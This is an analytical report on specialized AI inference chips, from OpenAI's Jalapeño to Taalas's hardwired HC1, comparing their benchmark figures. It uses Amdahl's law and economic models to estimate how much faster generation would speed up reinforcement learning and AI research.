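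The GPU in that comparison had no circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers, which Nvidia has since added. Memory already limited the TPU on four of the six programs in the test, and the engineers calculated that the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

### Jalapeño

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places it in the same broad family as the TPU, because it also has a grid of multipliers in which the weights stay still while other data moves past them. Each core has its own nearby slice of memory, which reduces the delays that slow GPUs down. Jalapeño runs language models from any developer.

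OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) followed in August. It compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, two systems from the Blackwell generation of GPUs, on three open models. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The table lists Jalapeño's figure first.

| Model and its parameters | Nvidia system | Most tokens per second per kilowatt | Time to complete a request | Top speed for one user (tokens a second) |
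|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 / 1.80 seconds (1.7 times) | 1,459 / 535 (2.7 times) |
| DeepSeek R1, 670 billion | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 / 5.99 seconds (3.6 times) | 700 / 169 (4.1 times) |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 / 5.31 seconds (3.4 times) | 694 / 182 (3.8 times) |

OpenAI calculated efficiency by dividing the number of tokens each chip read and wrote per second by its rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. A single GB300 still handled more tokens than a Jalapeño, about 16,500 a second on DeepSeek R1 compared with about 13,700. OpenAI cares more about power than output per chip because it has more trouble getting electricity for its data centres than money or floor space.

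In the same results, Jalapeño handled 54 to 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt at the top speed that the Nvidia systems could offer one user. A GPU has to give up nearly all batching to reach that speed, while Jalapeño can still serve many users. The gap in tokens per kilowatt between the two chips on DeepSeek R1 can therefore be 1.7-fold or 104-fold, depending on how fast the customer wants the answer.

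SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark with OpenAI's engineers in their lab. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) were impressed but thought OpenAI had compared its chip with the wrong competitor. Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice as much as a Blackwell GPU's, because it is a newer generation. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use the same generation, and Rubin systems were already starting to ship. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin delivers 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt.

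The 5.4 figure can't be compared directly with Jalapeño's 1.9-fold advantage over the GB200, because it uses GB200 results from 2025, when that chip's software was as immature as Rubin's is now. After allowing for this, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño generated more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about as many per dollar. Unlike Jalapeño's results, Rubin's also included speculative decoding, which Shan and colleagues estimate cuts the cost of a token by three to five times. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom charging OpenAI a lower margin than Nvidia would, rather than from the chip's design.

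These results are preliminary. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the benchmark used single short exchanges. Agents have long conversations, which put more strain on memory and scheduling. OpenAI planned to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, but SemiAnalysis expected most production in late 2027.

Jalapeño is also no use for training. This leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* quotes OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, as saying the company continues to "need a lot of Nvidia."

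### Keeping the weights on the chip

GPUs, recent TPUs and Jalapeño keep weights in separate memory chips stacked beside the processor. Chips from the American companies Cerebras and Groq store them in SRAM, a type of memory built from transistors on the processor chip itself. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much space that an ordinary chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

Cerebras fits more memory on each processor by making it from a whole wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips. Willison (2024) notes in *Cerebras Inference* that the processor is 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In August 2024 Cerebras began offering Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, at 1,800 tokens a second, and Willison got 1,833 in a trial. The 70-billion-parameter version ran at 450 tokens a second.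 Storing that model's weights at 16 bits each would take 140 gigabytes, and therefore at least four wafers.

Cerebras's on-chip memory delivers 21,000 terabytes a second, about 2,600 times as much as a B200's. Yet the chip generates tokens only three to six times as fast for one user on Llama 3.1 8B. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, other delays limit its speed, since each token has to pass through the model's layers one at a time.

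Cerebras has since moved to much larger models. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that OpenAI was offering selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at 750 tokens a second, up to ten times as fast as other versions of the model, which ran mostly on Nvidia GPUs. In a comparison by the investment firm Activant Capital, *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), a 10,000-token request to the open model Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service. Neither comparison isolates the chip's effect, because part of the difference in speed may come from how many customers each service puts on its machines.

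Groq's chips are ordinary in size, and each holds only about half a gigabyte. Nvidia acquired the technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that together hold 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, needs about 62 of the chips just to store its weights.

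The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Groq's rack at 3,431 tokens a second on that model, about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service, which reached 870. The test favoured Groq because its rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services shared their hardware among paying customers. Nvidia also showed a figure of 10,996 tokens a second on stage, which its speaker described as self-reported. Nvidia gave no result for a model with a trillion parameters, where the small memory would matter most.

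Nvidia and AMD, its main rival in GPUs, both present these chips as complements to GPUs. Nvidia says the LPX is for generating tokens quickly, while Rubin GPUs handle training and most other work. AMD announced a similar arrangement with Cerebras for the second half of 2026, in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the answers. In such systems, the specialized chip offers an advantage only in decode, the step that generates the answer.

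### Fixing the design of the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In 2024, the American startup Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. It forecast that a server with eight of these chips, processing very large batches, would generate a total of more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model. That would be about twenty times the output of eight H100s. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, puts the company's value at $10.3 billion.

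A twentyfold gain would be surprising. Dally's energy figures suggest that a GPU wastes little energy on instructions when it multiplies blocks of numbers, so a transformer-only chip can't save much there. Restricting the chip to transformers also doesn't reduce the weights it must fetch during decode. Shan and colleagues add that Etched's very large grids of multipliers can lose efficiency unless the batches are large or the model's dimensions fit the grid.

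Google plans to go further, according to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*. Its Frozen v2 project would build part of the design of Google's Gemini models into the chip's circuits. Engineers on the project expect six to ten times as many tokens per unit of energy as from Google's newest TPUs. The weights would remain replaceable, although some news reports describe Frozen v2 as a chip with Gemini built in. Google could load a new version of Gemini as long as it kept the same underlying design.

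An earlier proposal, led by Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, would have built the weights into the chip too. Google dropped it because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and become outdated too quickly, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*.

The sixfold to tenfold gain is a projection for a chip that Google might deploy in 2028, and Google hasn't confirmed the project. If ordinary TPUs doubled in efficiency by then, the chip's advantage over them would shrink to between threefold and fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* reports that engineers hadn't decided how much of the model to fix in the hardware, and that Google would make fewer of these chips than TPUs. Google had already split its TPUs into separate versions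 for training and inference in April 2026.

### Fixing the weights

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has built the kind of chip that Google decided against. In February 2026 it showed the HC1, which has Llama 3.1 8B wired into its circuits and can't run any other model. AMD agreed to buy the company in August.

The weights sit in read-only memory, as part of the chip's wiring. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Taalas founder Ljubisa Bajic as saying that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it, though he wouldn't explain how. The chip therefore never has to fetch a weight. A smaller area of SRAM holds the KV cache and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

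Taalas's HC1 chip generates 16,960 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras's chip generates 1,981 on the same model, with about 75 times as many transistors. Taalas measured 353 for Nvidia's B200, which makes the HC1 48 times as fast. But ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives a B200 figure of 594, also from Taalas, which would make the HC1 only about 29 times as fast.

Outsiders have confirmed the HC1's approximate speed, but not the comparison with the B200. Anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens a second from its own trial.

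The 48-fold figure is for one user, and a B200 could have served many others at the same time. Costs are harder to compare. *Taalas HC1*, published in a Taalas contractor's newsletter, The Kaitchup, puts the HC1 at $0.0075 per million tokens and Cerebras at $0.10, about 13 times as much. But the Cerebras figure is what the company charged customers, while the HC1 was a demonstration chip and Taalas hadn't announced a price.

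The HC1 also produces worse answers than the same model on a GPU. To fit everything on one chip, Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which the contractor says clearly hurt quality. The model was weak to begin with. According to heise, a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic concedes that the model is "clearly not on the leading edge" and promises standard 4-bit weights in the next generation.

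### From a small model to a frontier one

The HC1 shows that a language model can run without fetching its weights from memory, and that this makes it many times faster for one user. The principle doesn't depend on the model being old or small, but it is much less certain that the speed advantage would hold for a model as large as the leading ones.

The next version of the chip should hold 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 50 chips. 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, compares this with at least 2,000 Groq chips and dozens of GPUs for a model of the same size. But each of the 50 chips would hold a different part of the model and need its own wiring pattern, and every token would have to pass through all of them. Taalas has simulated such a system for DeepSeek R1 and estimates that it would produce 12,000 tokens a second at 7.6 cents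 per million tokens, ten times the cost for the small model.

DeepSeek R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and many leading models now work in a similar way. A GPU running R1 for one user therefore fetches only about a twentieth of the weights per token. A hardwired chip needs circuits for all of them, and most would be idle at any moment. Llama 3.1 8B uses every weight for every token, so it suits Taalas's hardwired approach unusually well.

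Long prompts are another problem. Taalas tested the HC1 with prompts of 1,000 tokens, but the median prompt is 140,000 tokens in the records of real coding agents that SemiAnalysis uses for a newer benchmark. A chip has to store and read a far larger KV cache for prompts that long, and fixing the weights in the hardware doesn't shrink that cache.

A model fixed in silicon also goes out of date. Taalas says it can put a new model on a chip in two months by changing only two layers of wiring, and that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customizing the chips for it. The Next Platform adds that the time between major models is lengthening and that users grow attached to their current ones. Google evidently judged the risk differently. A plateau in AI progress would help Taalas's case, since companies would be more willing to fix a model in silicon if they didn't expect a better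 one soon.

Taalas planned to have a frontier-class model running on its second-generation chips by the end of 2026, which would answer several of these questions. AMD (2026) says it will build the technology into systems with its own GPUs. The Chinese report describes a possible arrangement in which customers would try a model on GPUs and move it to hardwired chips once they were satisfied with it.

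### Whether the least flexible chips gain the most

The table lists the chips roughly from most to least flexible. It omits Etched because the company's figure was a forecast for a chip it had not yet delivered.

| Chip | What it can run | Gain | Compared with | Model in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Many models, including training | 3–6 times, speed for one user | Nvidia B200 | 8 billion parameters |
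| First TPU | Many neural networks, no training | 15–30 times, speed | CPU and GPU of its day | Google's own networks |
| Jalapeño | Language models, no training | 2.7–4.1 times, speed for one user | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 120 billion to 1 trillion |
| Groq 3 LPX | Models that fit in its small memory | 4 times, speed for one user | Next-fastest public service | 31 billion |
| Frozen v2 | Gemini models of one design | 6–10 times, tokens per unit of energy (projected) | Google's newest TPU | None yet |
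| Taalas HC1 | One model | 29–48 times, speed for one user | Nvidia B200 | 8 billion |

The least flexible chip in the table has the largest gain, but among the others, less flexibility doesn't consistently mean a larger gain. The first TPU could run many kinds of neural network and still gained far more than Jalapeño, because it was competing with a GPU that ran them poorly. Bitcoin ASICs also competed with hardware poorly suited to their task, whereas Jalapeño had to beat GPUs that Nvidia had spent a decade adapting to neural networks.

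The results are also hard to compare because Taalas ran a model less than a hundredth the size of the largest one OpenAI used. Nobody has published a measurement of a hardwired chip running a trillion-parameter model, so the table can't show how much of the HC1's lead comes from giving up flexibility and how much from running a model small enough to fit on one chip.

The fairest comparison is between Taalas and Cerebras, which ran the same model and both kept its weights on the chip. Taalas was 8.6 times as fast with far fewer transistors. Some of this advantage came from using less precise weights, but most of the rest probably comes from permanently fixing the weights in read-only memory. This makes the chip less flexible, but the memory is compact enough to put a weight and its multiplier in the same place.

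Software can make the same trade on an ordinary GPU. TileRT, which SemiAnalysis tested on GLM-5, prepares the entire model in advance as one continuous program, removing most of the delays between steps. On eight B200s it generated 494 tokens a second for one user, 1.9 times the best conventional result overall and 3.6 times the best at the same precision. But it supports only a few models and serves one request at a time. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for their fast services, on GPUs they would have owned anyway. Any such speedup on GPUs reduces the advantage of buying a specialized chip.

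GPUs are also easier to reassign. If customers suddenly want more cheap answers and fewer fast ones, the operator of a GPU data centre can change the settings, while the owner of chips built for speed has to leave some of them idle. To avoid a similar problem, OpenAI did not split Jalapeño into separate chips for prefill and decode. Each chip could have been more efficient at its own phase, but OpenAI expected the balance between the two phases to keep changing, as it had when models began to reason at length and then to work as agents.

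The company in the software example would have a more basic problem with Taalas's HC1, which can't load new weights except for changes small enough to fit in an adapter. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights after each round of attempts, and the updated model has to produce the next round. Jalapeño, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's chips can all load new weights. The HC1 could still run a fixed model that graded the attempts or wrote practice problems, but it couldn't produce most of the tokens the company was paying for.

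## How much of a chip's speed-up reaches AI research

A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast doesn't make AI research ten times as fast, because generating tokens is only part of the work. The improvement loop in the software example has five parts:

1. The model generates attempts, which in this case are programs.
2. A verifier checks them.
3. The training process adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever produced the attempts that worked.
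4. Researchers run experiments to find out which changes to the model or its training help.
5. They decide what to try next.

The first three parts repeat hundreds of times in one training run, and an entire training run may be a single experiment. A chip that can only run models speeds up the first part. If AI systems do some of the research, the chip also speeds up the fifth part, because AI systems think by generating tokens.

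### Where the time goes in reinforcement learning

Generating attempts usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step, which is one round of generating attempts, checking them and updating the weights. In the paper's own smaller tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

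Generation takes up a larger share of each training step when attempts are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a model learning to code and 91% for one learning mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. The lowest figures come from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained models to reason in Cantonese. In a short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 23% for one with 30 billion. In a later stage, the models wrote much longer reasoning, and the shares rose to 81% and 87%.

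Two studies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters report figures in the middle of the range. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training methods, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50%. Most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers rarely publish such figures.

*Jet-RL* (2026) splits each training step into three parts according to the kind of computation needed. Generating attempts is mostly decode (writing tokens), grading them with other models is prefill (reading tokens), and updating the weights is ordinary training. A chip designed for decode therefore doesn't speed up the other two parts.

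Checking the attempts can take almost no time. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, scoring them took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps. But Gholipour and colleagues point out that checking can delay training if the verifier has to run a large set of software tests or use another model to judge the attempts. Sending the updated weights back to the chips that generate the attempts also takes time.

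Part of the generation time is spent waiting, because the training process usually can't update the model until the longest attempt finishes. In the later stage of the Cantonese project, the larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. In one step that *History Rhymes* describes, the first GPU to finish its attempts was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A company training a model therefore has some use for a chip that is very fast for a single user, even though the company generates thousands of attempts at once.

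### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how fast the whole job can become. Engineers now write this as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that goes to the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

*SortedRL* (2026) puts the share of computing spent on generation at up to 70% when attempts can run to 16,000 tokens. Suppose a training step takes 100 minutes, with 70 spent generating attempts and 30 on everything else. A chip that generates twice as fast cuts the 70 minutes to 35, so the step takes 65 minutes and runs 1.5 times as fast. A chip that generates ten times as fast cuts the step to 37 minutes, making it 2.7 times as fast. At 48 times, the figure Taalas gave for its hardwired chip, the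 step takes about 31.5 minutes and runs 3.2 times as fast. Even if generation took no time, the other 30 minutes would remain, so the step could run at most about 3.3 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the share, as the table shows.

| Share of time spent generating | Generation 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 48 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
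| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 70% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 91% | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 9.2 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 14 times | 20 times |

Replacing a chip that speeds up generation tenfold with one that speeds it up 48-fold barely raises the overall speed-up if generation takes 70% of the running time, but doubles it if generation takes 95%. Longer reasoning increases that share, so the trend towards it makes a generation chip more valuable, provided the chip can load new weights, which Taalas's cannot.

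The same arithmetic applies to money. The company in the software example declined to pay $10 billion for its next gain. If generation accounted for 70% of that cost and became ten times cheaper, the gain would cost $3.7 billion: $0.7 billion for generation and the same $3 billion as before for everything else. If generation accounted for 95%, the gain would cost $1.45 billion. The company had been willing to pay $1 billion for the previous gain, so it would probably pay $1.45 billion but might still refuse to pay $3.7 billion.

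If programmers first doubled the speed of generation on ordinary GPUs, the 100-minute step would take 65 minutes, with 35 spent generating. A tenfold chip would then cut it to 33.5 minutes, a speed-up of 1.9 times instead of 2.7. Programmers are working hard to speed up generation. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making it more efficient or getting more learning out of each attempt. *R³L* (2026) describes one such method, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and retries them. On a mathematics task, generation took 774 seconds a step with this method, compared with 1,148 with a standard one. But updating the weights, which a decode chip can't speed up, took 226 seconds instead of 121, which offset part of the saving.

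Developers can also overlap the stages by updating the model on one group of chips while another group generates the next attempts. In the 100-minute example, the step would then take 70 minutes, the length of its slowest stage. A chip that generated attempts ten times faster would cut generation to 7 minutes, but the other work would still take 30, so the step would be 2.3 times faster. The drawback of overlapping is that the model learns partly from attempts that an older version of itself produced.

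Using a different chip for generation than for training can also interfere with learning. The training update depends on how likely the model was to choose each token, and two chips that round numbers differently can give different probabilities for the same weights. Gholipour and colleagues warn that this silently distorts the update. The risk is greater for chips that gain speed by using much less precise numbers.

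### What more attempts buy

Amdahl's law assumes the amount of work stays the same. A developer with a faster chip could instead keep the step at 100 minutes and generate ten times as many attempts. The chip's value then depends on how much the extra attempts help.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in every thousand attempts. Its chance of finding a solution is about 1% with 10 attempts, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore brings within reach problems that the model solves about a tenth as often. If a test contains similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, each tenfold increase raises the model's score by about the same amount.

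Brown and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a test of real software problems, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one correct solution for 56%, a gain of about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. A chip that cut the cost of each attempt to a tenth would allow one such increase on the same budget. The gains must eventually shrink, because the score can't rise above 100%.

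These gains require a reliable verifier. When the researchers had to choose an answer without one, by taking the most common answer or using another model as a grader, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Often at least one attempt was correct, but these methods didn't select it.

Extra attempts at a problem can help train a model as well as help it find an answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training process compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail or all succeed, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. More attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds on a hard problem, but on an easy problem they may all succeed, so a developer has to choose problems well to benefit from cheaper generation. According to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, the early part of a training run produces a disproportionate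 share of the improvement.

### One step or lasting growth

If capability follows the logarithm of computing, a faster chip raises it once without changing how fast it grows afterwards. The relationship is

capability = a × log₁₀(computing)

where a is the gain from a tenfold increase. If computing grows fivefold every year, capability rises by a × log₁₀(5), or about 0.7a, each year. A chip that makes the computing 2.7 times as effective adds a × log₁₀(2.7), or about 0.43a, in one step. Growth then continues at 0.7a a year, as it would have without the chip. The developer has moved ahead by about seven months.

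The same 2.7-fold gain is worth more time during a plateau. If the company's budget stopped growing and its computing increased only because ordinary chips improved, at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, the gain would equal about two and a half years of progress. There would be a noticeable jump, and then progress would be as slow as before. A lasting recovery would require larger budgets, chips that keep improving at a faster rate, or a change in how capability depends on computing.

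AI researchers could use the extra capability from the chip to find better methods, which would raise capability further. Suppose each gain in capability leads to another 0.6 times as large. A gain of one unit would lead to another of 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, and the total would level off at 2.5 units. If each gain instead led to one 1.1 times as large, the gains would keep growing, and the chip would have restarted progress permanently unless something else ran short.

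In this simple model, a faster chip makes the first gain and every later gain larger, but it can't raise the multiplier from 0.6 to 1.1. The chip could produce self-sustaining progress only if the multiplier itself rises with capability. For example, a slightly better AI researcher might be able to finish projects that earlier ones always abandoned. The first gain could then lift AI researchers past the level at which each round of improvement leads to a bigger one. Cheaper inference would also let a developer run more AI researchers for the same money.

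Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. In their model, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research effort by about 17%, and they estimate the actual effect at about 9%. If the effect keeps getting stronger, a well-timed chip could bring forward the moment when it becomes strong enough. (This leaves out AI that designs better chips, which would add another loop.)

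A plateau would be some evidence that AI researchers are not close to sustaining progress by themselves, since progress would be less likely to have stalled if they were. The chip would need to close the remaining gap, and there might be only one chance to do so.

### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

Even very fast AI researchers might have to wait for experiments. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to thinking and coding, and half to training test models. A chip that can't train models could speed up only the thinking and coding. By Amdahl's law, making that half infinitely fast would only double the project's speed.

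The strongest argument for a computing bottleneck is that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full size and can't replace those tests with reasoning. Developers already spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of the models it released. If ten times as many AI researchers had to share the same computing, each would have a tenth as much.

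The opposing argument is that researchers can adapt when computing is scarce. They can test ideas in smaller models, end failing experiments early and write code that runs faster. Above all, they can choose better experiments. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result has in effect doubled the available computing.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this last ability in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data and improving trained models. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI coder ran them on a single Nvidia H100 GPU for up to 40 hours, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coder under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for judging the models.

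Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as them. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, ten months of improvement in models would help as much as a chip that ran the experiments ten times as fast. But a plateau in AI progress might stop that trend too, and better hardware would then matter more.

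This is good evidence that AI can reduce the computing some research needs, but weaker evidence about research at the leading developers. All the problems ran on one GPU and could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could have been chance. The best score that models reached, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

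The study also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments, which matters most for a chip that only runs models. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to decide beforehand when it would abandon an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The total cost of the work rose by 53%.

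Models are getting better at predicting experiments' results, which could let them skip some experiments. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, they closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn's trendline reaches 90% in October 2030.

Making the AI models cheaper to run would save a large part of the cost of work on this scale. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the study's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the GPU cost $100, which suggests that most of the money went to running the models. In a project whose experiments needed thousands of GPUs, running the models would probably account for a much smaller share of the cost, so an inference chip would save a smaller share too.

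A chip's effect on research also depends on whether it makes each experiment faster or only cheaper. Faster experiments let researchers use each result sooner to design the next one, while cheaper experiments only let them run more at once. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the gain from faster experiments, so their figures don't show how well an AI researcher would use more chips.

Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for AI than choosing experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test contained only 92 pairs and treated human opinion as the right answer. Still, the result suggests that a developer with cheaper AI researchers could waste much of the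 saving on unpromising projects.

Historical data don't settle the argument. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, studied spending on researchers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the leading models, researchers and computing became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Which result applies depends largely on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models.

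It also affects how close AI is to improving itself without help. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that AI directs every experiment and that developers spend nothing on human researchers. Progress then sustained itself for most plausible values of the return to having better researchers. But if a third of spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on what AI can do on one GPU carrying over to the largest projects.

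### Google's evidence from late 2026

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. This would fit Amdahl's law if faster coding left researchers waiting for experiments, reviews and decisions.

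Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in November, when he told the Financial Times that AI helping to build its successors was a significant factor in the lab's recent advances and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of the computing that Google uses to develop the next versions of Gemini.

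Both accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may contribute to many of them while progress stays at its usual pace. The October report is better evidence about speed because it looked for an acceleration across the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu gave an overall judgement about a product the company sells.

Decrypt also reports that Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment. If that is right, more computing was still improving Google's models, and cheaper chips would have been useful to Google. They would probably have helped most if they could train models and run experiments as well as generate tokens.

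## How quickly a new chip can arrive

A new chip can't do much for AI research until thousands of copies are running in data centres, which takes years. In that time, rivals can respond, ordinary chips can improve, and the method the chip was designed for may fall out of use.

### From decision to data centre

Designers first decide which calculations the chip will do, how much memory it will have and how data will move around it. Engineers then describe the circuits in code called RTL and check the code in simulation. They turn it into a layout of transistors and wires, and adjust the layout until every signal arrives in time. Finally, they send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Futurum, an analyst firm that works for technology companies, says in *Jalapeño in Nine Months* that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for a leading AI chip.

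The factory prints the design onto silicon in dozens of layers. The US Semiconductor Industry Association has said that making, packaging and testing a chip can take up to 26 weeks. Engineers then test the first chips and usually find faults. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14% of projects got the chip right on the first attempt. Fixing a fault in the wiring may require only a few new masks, the patterned plates that the factory prints from, but fixing one in the transistors can mean repeating most of the process.

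Volume production also depends on memory and packaging. Only three companies make large amounts of the fast stacked memory that most AI chips use, and one of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to that memory, is scarce too. Futurum calls it the industry's chokepoint and thinks it could delay Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, more than its design did.

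The finished chips then need a building with enough electricity. Shan and colleagues report that connecting to the grid repeatedly takes longer than getting the hardware or constructing the building, so some operators install their own gas turbines.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that one version of an ambitious AI chip could cost $500 million, and that the software and equipment around it could double that cost. Tape-out alone costs tens of millions of dollars, and a company whose chip fails has to pay for another one. The company in the software example paid $1 billion for its last gain, so the wait would probably deter it more than the price.

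| Stage | Typical time | Typical cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, circuits and layout | 18–24 months is fast | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hiring, leaks, partners' announcements |
| First silicon | 3–6 months | Tens of millions | Very little |
| Corrections | Weeks to 6 months each | Up to tens of millions each | Postponed launches |
| Volume production, memory and packaging | A year or more to reach full volume | Thousands of dollars a chip | Suppliers' orders and forecasts |
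| Installation | Months if power is ready, years if not | Tens of billions per gigawatt, including chips | Planning applications, grid requests, satellite images |

Rivals and governments knew that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was coming, and roughly on what scale, long before they could tell how good it was. Reuters reported in October 2023 that OpenAI was considering making its own chips, and a year later that it was working with Broadcom and with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of custom chips. OpenAI didn't publish detailed performance figures until August 2026.

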